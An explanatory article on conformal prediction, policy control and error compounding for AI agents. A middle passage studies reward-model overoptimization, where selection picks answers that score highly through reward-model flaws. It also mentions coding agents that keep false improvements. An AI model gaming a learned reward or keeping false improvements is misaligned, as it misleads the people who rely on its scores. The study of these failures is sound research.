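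Jin and Ren's method gives prediction sets with selection-conditional coverage, meaning that among selected cases, the sets contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose the hotel assistant picks the hotel with the highest predicted rating from 50 new ones and needs a prediction set for the rating its guest will give.

1. The engineer takes a calibration hotel and swaps it with the chosen one.
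2. She checks whether the assistant would have picked the calibration hotel if it had been among the 50.
3. She repeats this for every calibration hotel, keeps those that the assistant would have picked, and sets the threshold from their scores alone.

The hotels she keeps would have led to the same selection, so they remain exchangeable with the chosen one after the choice. The usual argument about ranks then applies to this smaller group. The method requires that the new and old hotels be exchangeable before selection and that the selection rule not depend on the order of the calibration data.

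This method leaves few calibration cases. If the 50 candidates come from the same population as 1,000 calibration hotels, on average only about 39 of the 1,000 would have beaten the other 49 candidates. That is usually enough for a 95% prediction set, but not for a 99% set, which needs 99 cases. The calculation also takes longer if the selection rule uses the outcomes in the calibration data, because the engineer must then repeat the check for every possible outcome of the new case.

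In Jin and Ren's experiments on drug discovery and health risks, ordinary conformal sets covered the selected cases too rarely under some selection rules and more often than necessary under others. The sets from their method had the guaranteed coverage throughout.

A weaker standard is the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the true outcome. This share counts as zero when no case is selected, so the rate can be low even if the sets for selected cases are often wrong. Suppose an agent considers one case at a time, acts on 10% of them, and has a wrong prediction set in half of the cases on which it acts. Its false coverage rate is only 5%, because the 90% of cases on which it doesn't act count as zero.

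### Prediction sets for the action the agent takes

Sometimes the agent chooses among actions on the same case, such as which of two emails to send to a customer. Each action has its own potential outcome, and the agent sees only the outcome of the one it takes. Per-action coverage requires that each email's prediction set contain that email's outcome in 90% of cases. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) points out that this does not guarantee 90% coverage for the email the agent actually sends.

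Suppose there are two emails, and the lower bound on sales in each email's prediction set is usually $6. But 10% of the time, independently for each email, the bound is $8 and actual sales are lower than that. The max–min rule picks the email with the higher bound, so it sends an email with a wrong bound whenever at least one of the two bounds is wrong. This happens in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of cases.

Zheng and Jin instead require policy-coupled coverage, which means that the set for the action selected by the max–min rule must contain the resulting outcome with probability at least 1 − α. This requirement is partly circular, because the sets themselves determine which action's set has to be right. In the email example, the engineer could meet it by lowering each set's rate of false promises to about 5.1%. If one email were always clearly better, she wouldn't have to improve the other email's sets,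 because the agent would never choose that email.

They prove that if an agent knows only that its sets have policy-coupled coverage, the max–min rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. They also prove that, for an agent seeking this guarantee, the best sets lead to decisions as good as those from optimizing the policy directly. Their two-stage conformal method achieves this coverage with finite data. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, the method maintained its coverage and led to better results than existing methods. A method that treated all actions as if they shared one outcome had worse coverage and worse results.

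The guarantee covers the prediction sets only when the agent's rule chooses the email. If a manager overrides the agent and sends the other email, that email's prediction set may be wrong far more than 10% of the time. The firm also has few records for calibrating the prediction sets of emails it has rarely sent, just as the hotel assistant had few records for guest houses.

### Selecting by a learned score

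In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers, and a reward model trained to predict people's ratings selects the one with the highest score. The score is an estimate of quality, so the optimizer's curse applies.

In the simplest case, the optimizer's curse inflates the chosen answer's score without making the answer worse. Suppose each score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.55, half from quality and half from error. Drawing more samples continues to improve the chosen answer's average quality, but only by half as much as its score rises.

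Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model scores every answer correctly except one in 1,000, which has quality 0 but gets a score of 10. Ordinary answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they almost never score above 5.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the sample contains a worthless answer with a score of 10 | Average quality of the selected answer |
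|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

Quality first rises as selection finds better answers, then falls as it picks answers that score highly because of the flaw. Halving every score would not help, since a score of 10 would become 5 and still be the highest. A correct Bayesian calculation would treat a score of 10 as evidence of an error and reject the answer, but to set it up, the engineer would have to know that such errors exist.

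Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. For best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the improvement in the large model's rating followed the formula d(a − bd). Here a and b are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, between selected and ordinary answers. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the large model's rating would peak at d = 2, or about 150 samples. Larger trained models delayed the decline. Because the experiment used models from 2022 and a simulated judge, its constants are weak evidence about current systems.

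Engineers often try to prevent over-optimization by limiting this divergence during training. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the limit can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so that one answer in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A model that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 100, although its answers are no better. Its divergence from the original model is only about 0.13, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers.

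Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the limit can lead to arbitrarily high quality. The reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, though they warned that other sources of reward might not be. In the graphics-code study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, most of the coding agents' attempts were false improvements, so an agent that kept its highest-scoring attempt could easily keep a false improvement after only a few tries.

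## Choosing how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

A limit on divergence controls how far a model moves from its predecessor, but it doesn't tell an engineer how often the model will fail. If she can tolerate failures in 10% of cases, she has to try several limits and count the failures under each, which means deploying unsafe versions to find out that they are unsafe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the failure rate instead. The user states the highest acceptable risk, α. The method then uses records of an older, safe policy to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.)

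The engineer could also reweight the old records to estimate the risk of many candidate policies and, among those with acceptable estimates, deploy the one furthest from the safe policy. But this choice is subject to the optimizer's curse, so the calibration has to account for it.

### Capping the new policy

The method caps the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the safe policy's at a number β. For each action a in situation x, it takes the smaller of

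π_new(a | x) and β × π_safe(a | x),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

Suppose an office assistant finds pairs of similar files and either merges them or leaves them alone. Half of all merges lose something important, and leaving files alone never does. The safe policy merges 10% of the time and the new one 80%, so their risks are 5% and 40%. With β = 0.5, the new policy's probability for each action is capped at half the safe policy's. This lowers merging from 0.8 to 0.05 and keeps leaving at 0.2, which is below its cap of 0.45. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives 20% merging and 80% leaving, so the risk is 10%.

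| Cap β | Share of pairs merged | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 or more | 80% | 40% |

At β = 0.5, the rescaling multiplies every probability by 4, so no action becomes more than 0.5 × 4 = 2 times as likely as under the safe policy. The risk therefore can't exceed 10%, twice the safe policy's 5%, whichever actions are dangerous.

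The assistant can follow the capped policy without retraining. It draws an action from the safe policy and always accepts a merge, but accepts a decision to leave files alone with probability 4/9. If it rejects an action, it draws again. It accepts half of its draws overall, so each decision takes two draws on average. Because the cap applies only when the assistant acts, the same two policies can serve users with different values of α.

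### Searching from cautious to bold

In practice, the engineer doesn't know that half of the merges fail. She has only the safe policy's records, so she gives them importance weights to match the capped policy. She also adds an imaginary record for the next action, with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, B. She then raises β step by step from a small value and keeps the last value before the weighted risk exceeds α.

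The 10% risk in the example leaves out this finite-sample correction. Suppose she has 100 records, including ten merges, of which five failed. At β = 0.5, each merge has a weight of 2 and each other record has a weight of 8/9. With B = 1, the weighted risk is (5 × 2 + 2)/(100 + 2), or 11.8%, which is above the 10% limit. The search stops at about β = 0.41, where the true risk is 8.5%. With 1,000 records in the same proportions, the search stops at 0.49, where the true risk is 9.8%.

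The search can be more cautious than necessary because risk doesn't always rise with β. Suppose the assistant can also archive files, which is harmless, and every merge now fails. The safe policy leaves 80% of pairs alone, merges 10% and archives 10%, while the new one leaves 10% alone, merges 20% and archives 70%. As β grows, the risk climbs from 10% to 40% and then falls to 20% as archiving replaces merging. With a 25% limit, and ignoring the finite-sample correction, the search stops at β = 0.5, even though the new policy would be acceptable without any cap. But if the engineer skipped the failing values, she might accept a policy far from the safe one that passed only by luck.

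### The guarantee and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if every failure counts as 1. The stability term ε limits the average relative change in the chosen β when the engineer swaps one case in her records for another. The proof has three main steps:

1. Suppose the search could use the true loss of the next action. Its result would then depend only on the whole collection of cases, not on which came last, so the permutation weights would keep the risk at or below α.
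2. The real search uses B in place of the unknown loss, so it stops at the same point or earlier.
3. The real search also depends on which case is missing from the records. But a 1% change in β changes any action's probability by at most about 1% of its value, so the extra risk is small if β hardly moves.

In the example with 100 records, replacing one harmless decision with a failed merge lowers β from 0.41 to 0.34, a relative change of 20%. If every swap changed β this much, the bound would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. Most swaps replace one harmless case with another and change β much less. With 1,000 records, swapping a harmless decision for a failed merge changes β by about 2%, and the bound would be only 12% even if every swap had that effect.

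The second step is not enough on its own, because a more cautious setting can have a higher risk. Prinster and colleagues show this with a three-case example for a related method that adjusts a loss instead of a policy. Whichever case is new, a search based on the other two stops at the setting where the new case's loss is highest, so the average loss is 1.5 times α.

### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

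Prinster and colleagues tested the related method, generalized conformal risk control, on answers to medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers and GPT-4o had split them into separate claims. To limit the share of remaining claims that were false, the method removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold. This share can go up or down as the threshold rises, since a stricter filter may also remove true claims. The method kept the share at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The test supports the cautious search, but it involved no change of policy.

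The active-learning test did involve one. The model tended to request labels for unusual records, and the researchers marked many of these off limits. On three datasets, including the airfoil data, policy control kept violations at the chosen limit of α = 0.2 while the model's error fell. In some cases the error ended lower than it did without the limit.

The sequence design experiments used artificial problems that imitate the search for useful biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols and learned from their scores. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without the method, but stayed under control with it while the scores still improved. The limits that slightly improved the final result allowed more than 60% of sequences to be infeasible, so these experiments are better evidence that the method avoids wasted trials than that it makes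 a dangerous system safe.

A further test, on an artificial two-dimensional problem, set the limit on violations at 40%. A standard method for avoiding forbidden regions exceeded this limit at all three settings of its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are. Adding policy control brought violations well below the limit, with similar or better results.

### A safe policy and known probabilities

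The guarantee requires a policy whose risk is already known to be at most α. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing system qualifies if the user accepts its risk, so the requirement is easy to meet when α is 40%. It is much harder when failures must be rare. An assistant that has handled 100 cases without a failure could still have a risk as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that its risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

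The safe policy also limits which actions the new one can take. If the safe assistant never deletes files, the capped probability of deletion is zero for every β, however useful deletion might be. If it deletes one file in a million, the records probably don't show what happens when it does. The method can make familiar actions more common, but to try an unfamiliar one, the engineer first needs a safe policy that sometimes takes it.

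Calculating the cap requires the probability of each action under both policies. For text from a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of successive tokens, which are words or parts of words, so small differences between the policies compound. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the safe one does, the whole text becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and a cap near 1 would remove almost all of that increase. If an agent reasons before it acts, many lines of reasoning can lead to the same action, and the engineer would have to add up the probabilities of all of them to find the action's total probability.

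### When the average hides a bad deployment

The guarantee limits the average risk over many possible sets of records, but a firm usually has only one set. Suppose every set of 100 records contains ten merges, each with an even chance of failing. With a 10% limit, the search chooses policies whose risk averages 9.3%, but 38% of the sets lead to a policy with a risk above 10%, and about 5% lead to one with a risk of 17% or more. This happens because few of the recorded merges in those sets happened to fail.

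In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a stronger guarantee, that the deployed policy's true risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. They estimate the risk of each policy in a finite list of candidates, add the same safety margin to every estimate, and keep the candidates whose totals are at most α. If no candidate passes, the agent uses its safe policy.

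The margin has to cover the largest amount by which the records understate any candidate's risk. If the engineer knew the distribution of this largest error, she could set the margin to the value that the error stays below with probability 1 − δ. With that probability, every candidate that passed would be safe, so the agent could pick any of them. For example, with a margin of 2.5 percentage points and a risk limit of 10%, candidates with estimated risks of 4% and 7% pass, but one with an estimated risk of 9% fails.

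The real distribution is unknown, so Guo and colleagues approximate it with a bootstrap:

1. For each record and each candidate, they calculate how much the record pulls the risk estimate up or down.
2. They multiply each record's contributions by a random number from the standard normal distribution, using the same number for all candidates, and add up the results for each candidate.
3. They note the largest sum, repeat the process many times, and use the 1 − δ quantile of these largest sums as the margin.

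All candidates use the same records, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Using the same random numbers for every candidate preserves this pattern, so the margin can be narrower than one that divides the failure probability equally among the candidates.

The theorem behind the margin is asymptotic, so it guarantees that the chance of exceeding α is at most δ only in the limit as the number of rounds grows. It also assumes that the agent's past policies settle towards a fixed reference policy and that every policy gives every action at least some minimum probability. The theorem does not limit the risk in the first few rounds, when the agent has little data and may be changing quickly. The bound of Prinster and colleagues does apply in early rounds, but it covers only the average risk and requires exact weights and a small enough ε.

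Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions. In all three tests, it had the lowest risk of the methods compared, and the deployed policies met their limits about as often as intended. In the first two, the agent learned from data that its own earlier policies had gathered. The third used a sequence of models fixed in advance, so it involved no feedback. A fourth test, on the medical claims, also involved no feedback. There, the new method met its target reliably across 1,000 random splits of the data, while the earlier cautious search controlled the risk only on average.

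### Approximate weights

Both methods rely on permutation weights, which take too long to calculate exactly. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past policies as a single mixture, but their theorem doesn't cover the resulting error. Guo and colleagues instead make a table with a row for each policy and a column for each recorded action, where each entry is the probability the policy gives the action. They then use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. The last row gives the approximate weights for the new policy.

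We can check the result by hand for two cases. Suppose the safe assistant and the new one have each handled one pair of files, and the records show one merge and one pair left alone. The probability that the new policy made the merge is proportional to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability that the safe one did is proportional to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The exact weight for the merge is 0.72/0.74, or 97%, but the Sinkhorn algorithm gives 86%. Two cases are an extreme test, and Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their experiments.

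Another approximation, which is harder to check, is to keep each learned policy as it is. Guo and colleagues do this, and so does the mixture method. Exact weights would require retraining the agent for every possible order of its past data. The approximation ignores how the agent responds to its own data, which is the source of feedback covariate shift. In the earlier example with three hotel bookings, it would give the 4-star booking 47% of the weight, as ordinary weights do, instead of 7%.

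### When the surroundings react

Like other methods that reweight old data, these two assume a stable environment. If the failure rate of merges rose from 50% to 70% when the assistant merged twice as often, its risk at β = 0.5 would be 14% instead of 10%.

Robots that move among people can't avoid affecting how they move. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car that has to pass a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays outside some radius around it. If the car drives differently, the pedestrian may walk differently, so a radius calibrated under the old plan may be too small for the new one.

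The car starts with a radius its designers know is safe, such as 2 metres. It drives the same plan many times and records how far the pedestrian strays from the predicted path. Suppose it finds that 1.2 metres would have been enough. Before it changes its plan, it widens this radius by the maximum distance the change could shift the pedestrian's path. If each 1 m/s² change in the car's acceleration moves the pedestrian by at most 0.5 metres, and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², the car adds 0.2 metres and uses a radius of 1.4 metres. It then collects new data under the new plan and repeats the process.

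The extra margin accounts for the reaction in advance, as the guard does in *Performative Risk Control*. It also discourages large changes of plan, because they need a wider margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give conditions under which both the radius and the plan stabilize, and they demonstrate the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

The guarantee holds for each plan with a stated confidence, rather than only on average over calibration sets, but it requires many runs. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the pedestrian stays within the radius in 90% of runs, the car needs about 150 runs of each plan. With fewer, the formula gives no usable radius. With 1,000 runs, the radius must cover about 94% of the recorded paths.

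The limit on the pedestrian's reaction has to come from outside the data, and it can be very loose over long periods. If a small difference in her position can grow by 10% at each time step, it can be 117 times as large after 50 steps. The proof also assumes that small changes in the car's driving have small effects. But a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may cross if the car slows slightly and stay put if it doesn't, so a tiny change of plan can move her by several metres. To cover such a jump, the engineer would have to assume a reaction so strong that even modest changes of plan would need very wide margins.

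## Errors that compound over the steps of an agent's task

Policy control limits the risk of an agent's next action, but a task can take hundreds of actions. Suppose an office assistant needs 100 steps to reorganize a shared folder and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this calculation to find the longest task an agent can finish without error with a given probability s. If each step succeeds with probability p, that task has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, the length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long with the same probability.

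The formula assumes that an error doesn't make later errors more likely and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents can violate both assumptions, with opposite effects on the results.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the office assistant learned from recordings of a careful clerk, whose folders were always tidy. If it misfiles the contracts at step 10, it has to continue in a folder unlike any in the recordings. Its 99% accuracy was an average over the clerk's folders, so the assistant may be much less accurate from then on.

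Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let a task have T steps that each cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's average error rate in the states the expert reaches. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

For a deterministic expert, the bound follows from the timing of the first mistake:

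1. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states the expert reaches. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the learner's error rate at step t in those states.
2. After that mistake, the learner may get every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T). The sum in brackets is εT, so the total is εT².

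With ε = 0.1%, the limit is 2.5 for a task of 50 steps and 10 for one of 100 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.05 and 0.1.

The quadratic growth can actually occur. Suppose an assistant copies a yes-or-no value from each line of a spreadsheet to the next and accidentally flips it 1% of the time. After a flip, every line is wrong until another flip restores the correct value. Over 100 lines, about 29 values are wrong on average. A test that supplied the correct previous value each time would find only one error on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes the general formula behind this example from earlier work by Kääriäinen.

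### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train the learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner carry out the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat from step 2.

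The assistant's training data now include disordered folders, together with the clerk's advice on how to put them right.

Let ε be the learner's error rate in its own states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner controls the first t steps instead of the first t − 1, and the expert finishes the run in both cases, only the choice at step t differs. The extra cost is therefore at most u times the probability of an error at that step. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives a total extra cost of at most uTε.

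DAgger helps only where somebody can recover from the assistant's mistakes. If recovering from a misfiled document never takes the clerk more than two extra steps, u is 2. With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.1 instead of 2.5. But if the assistant can delete a file that every later step needs, u can be as large as T, and the limit is εT² again.

The error rates in the two bounds also differ, because the states a learner reaches are often harder than those the expert reaches. DAgger's guarantee uses the error rate of the best single policy on all the data collected, which is high if no available policy can handle both tidy and disordered folders. The proof treats each round as a step of a no-regret algorithm, as Farina and Perdomo's proof does for mixtures of models.

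DAgger also needs an expert who can give the correct action in whatever situations the learner reaches. In Ross and colleagues' test on Super Mario Bros., a planning program could do this at any moment. If the agent's task were filing documents, a clerk acting as the expert would have to look through many badly arranged folders.

### When longer tasks carry no penalty

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate per step. But a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the expert, so the error rate may fall as tasks get longer. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that this reduction can cancel the quadratic penalty.

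In the simplest case, the expert is deterministic and its policy is one of a list of M deterministic policies. The learner picks any policy on the list that matches all n recordings.

1. Suppose a policy departs from the expert at some step in more than a fraction q of tasks. The chance that it still matches all n recordings is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn).
2. The chance that any such policy on the list matches them all is at most M × e^(−qn).
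3. If q = ln(M/δ)/n, this chance is at most δ.

If the learner chooses among a million policies using 1,000 recordings of the expert, then with 95% confidence it departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of tasks, whether a task has ten steps or 1,000.

Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for much more general policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. If the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the task's length. If each step has its own reward, the reward lost relative to the expert grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square.

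The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, error can again grow with the square of the number of steps. Randomness in the expert's actions can also cause this growth, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

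For an office assistant, the first requirement is doubtful. The clerk may have moved a file because of a phone call that the recordings don't include, in which case no policy based on the recorded states can match her.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The counting argument above doesn't apply to a robot that chooses a steering angle, because the robot will nearly always be slightly off, whereas a model that chooses among a fixed set of words can match an expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in the worst case, a robot's error when it acts exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a single push dies away by itself.

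In the proof, the learner is in one of two possible systems and has too little data to tell which. Each system's expert keeps that system stable, but the same policy would make the other one unstable. Doing nothing would keep both stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth imitation the learner chooses destabilizes one of the systems, and small errors there keep growing. If they grew by 10% per step, an error of 0.1 millimetres would reach 1.4 metres after 100 steps. In a simulation of such a system, the learned policies eventually did worse than a controller that gave no input.

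The result for stable systems covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Engineers can get around it by having the robot commit to several actions at a time, or by using diffusion policies, which draw actions from more complex distributions. Both reduced the error in the simulation. Plain imitation also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions and did no worse on longer tasks, so errors do not always grow exponentially in such settings.

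### Language models that read their own mistakes

An agent built on a language model usually rereads its own earlier outputs at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in those outputs cause further errors. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to complete 15 turns without an error.

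The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy therefore could not fall just because the model had inherited a wrong total.

When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not causing their errors. Accuracy fell as errors in the history increased, and larger models were no less susceptible than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

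With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 however many earlier answers were wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the setup removed the reasoning from previous turns, so either fact could explain the result. Deleting all but the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning in other models. Asking models to recheck their work was less reliable, because they also made mistakes when rechecking.

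Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could do in one turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without reasoning, but GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, so current ones can probably add more. The test with false histories covered only one family of reasoning models, so it is weaker evidence about newer agents in general.

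To see whether self-conditioning occurs on realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These judgements are subjective, and an agent may also repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it.

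Deleting old turns from an agent's context keeps the agent from reading its mistakes but doesn't undo them. An assistant that misfiled contracts still has to work in the folder where it put them, even after the record of the mistake is deleted.

### Recoveries

Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it can't lower the chance of a perfect run. It matters when a task can still succeed after an error, because an agent that keeps making mistakes is less likely to recover.

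Suppose the office assistant has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, recovers with probability r per step.

| Chance of recovery per step, r | Chance of being on track after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 20% | 95% |

In all three rows, the chance of a run with no errors is 37%. An engineer who knew only the error rate could therefore be far too pessimistic about the final result. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that many agents retry failed tool calls and revise their plans, so a task can still succeed after a step fails.

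Recovery helps more with some errors than with others. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. An agent can be equally likely to make either error, but a warning before it sends the email is much more useful. Some errors also do damage that outlasts the task.

### Why calibrated steps can give an uncalibrated trajectory

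A monitor might estimate the chance that a whole trajectory succeeds by multiplying the confidence an agent reports at each step. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that this estimate can be wrong even if every report is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps, both must succeed, and the same toss decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% at each step is calibrated, and the product is 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

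With more steps, the range of possible success rates for the whole task can be wide. If 50 steps each succeed 99% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives 61%, but the true chance that all of them succeed can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 50% if no two errors ever occur in the same run, and 99% if they always occur together.

Multiplication does work with a different set of probabilities. If λₜ is the chance that step t fails in runs that have had no failure so far, the chance of a run without failures is exactly

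(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T).

The later terms are hard to estimate because fewer recorded runs get that far without an error. If λ is 1% at every step, about 366 of 1,000 recorded runs are still free of errors after 100 steps, and if it is 5%, about six are.

Lin and colleagues tested two language models on ALFWorld and found that steps were more likely to succeed when the earlier ones had. Multiplying the average success rates therefore understated the chance of an error-free run. In a separate test on linked questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from zero.

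Trajectory-level calibration avoids the multiplication by comparing forecasts with the final outcome of the task. For example, of the runs that get a 70% forecast after step 20, 70% should succeed, and the same standard applies at every other step. Because only the outcome counts, an agent that errs and recovers causes no difficulty. Each step has to be checked separately, because forecasts that are ten points too low after step 5 and ten points too high after step 40 can look calibrated when pooled. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, pooling hid overconfidence late in the task. The agents' own stated confidence also did not consistently beat a simple forecast based only on the step number.

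### Dividing an error limit among the steps

An engineer can keep a whole task within an error limit by dividing that limit among its steps. With a 5% limit and 50 steps, each step is allowed 5%/50 = 0.1%. This works because the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the steps' error rates, a rule called the union bound.

For conformal prediction sets, limiting each step's error rate to 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration cases per step. The same 999 runs can supply the cases for every step, but someone has to label all 50 steps of each run, or 49,950 labels in total. Calibrating each step at 5% instead would raise the union bound to 250%, which is too high to guarantee anything. If errors were independent, about 92% of runs would then contain at least one error.

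Li (2026) also proves a product version in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. If each step's limit holds among runs that have had no error so far, the chance of an error-free run is at least the product of the steps' success rates. For 50 steps and a total limit of 5%, multiplying instead of adding raises the limit per step only from 0.100% to about 0.103% and lowers the minimum number of cases only from 999 to 975.

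The union bound is looser when errors overlap. If one unreadable document causes errors at ten steps, the union bound counts all ten, although only one run has failed. Li measured how much accounting for overlap could tighten the bound in a security system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With enough data on both stages together, the bound on the whole system's risk was 13.7% tighter than the union bound, but with too little data it was looser. When Li combined separate guarantees for the two stages with an estimate of their overlap, the bound was only 0.6% tighter. With three or more steps, knowing the overlap between every pair isn't enough to determine the risk for the whole run.

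### Whole trajectories, stages and prefixes

Treating each run as a single calibration case reduces the minimum number of labelled runs for a 95% guarantee from 999 to 19. Li describes an existing method, PASC, that does this by giving each run the highest score of any of its steps and setting one threshold from these maxima. If a new run's maximum does not exceed the threshold, every prediction set in that run contains the true outcome. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

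However, a single difficult step can widen the prediction sets at all the others. The engineer also needs every step's score on the same runs, which she may not have if the steps come from different suppliers. And the agent must not act on the prediction sets, because its runs would then differ from the calibration runs.

Stage-wise risks add up exactly in the special case where each question gets its answer from at most one stage, because the errors then can't overlap. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies such systems, which send a question to a cheap model first and pass it on to a more expensive one if the first isn't confident. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the risk of the whole system. The engineer can divide the permitted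 risk among the stages and see which one exceeds its share. The main comparison allowed a risk of 45%, so it gives little evidence about how the method performs under strict limits. An assistant that carries out all 50 steps of a task can make several errors in one run, so the sum of its stepwise risks is again only an upper limit on the risk of the whole task.

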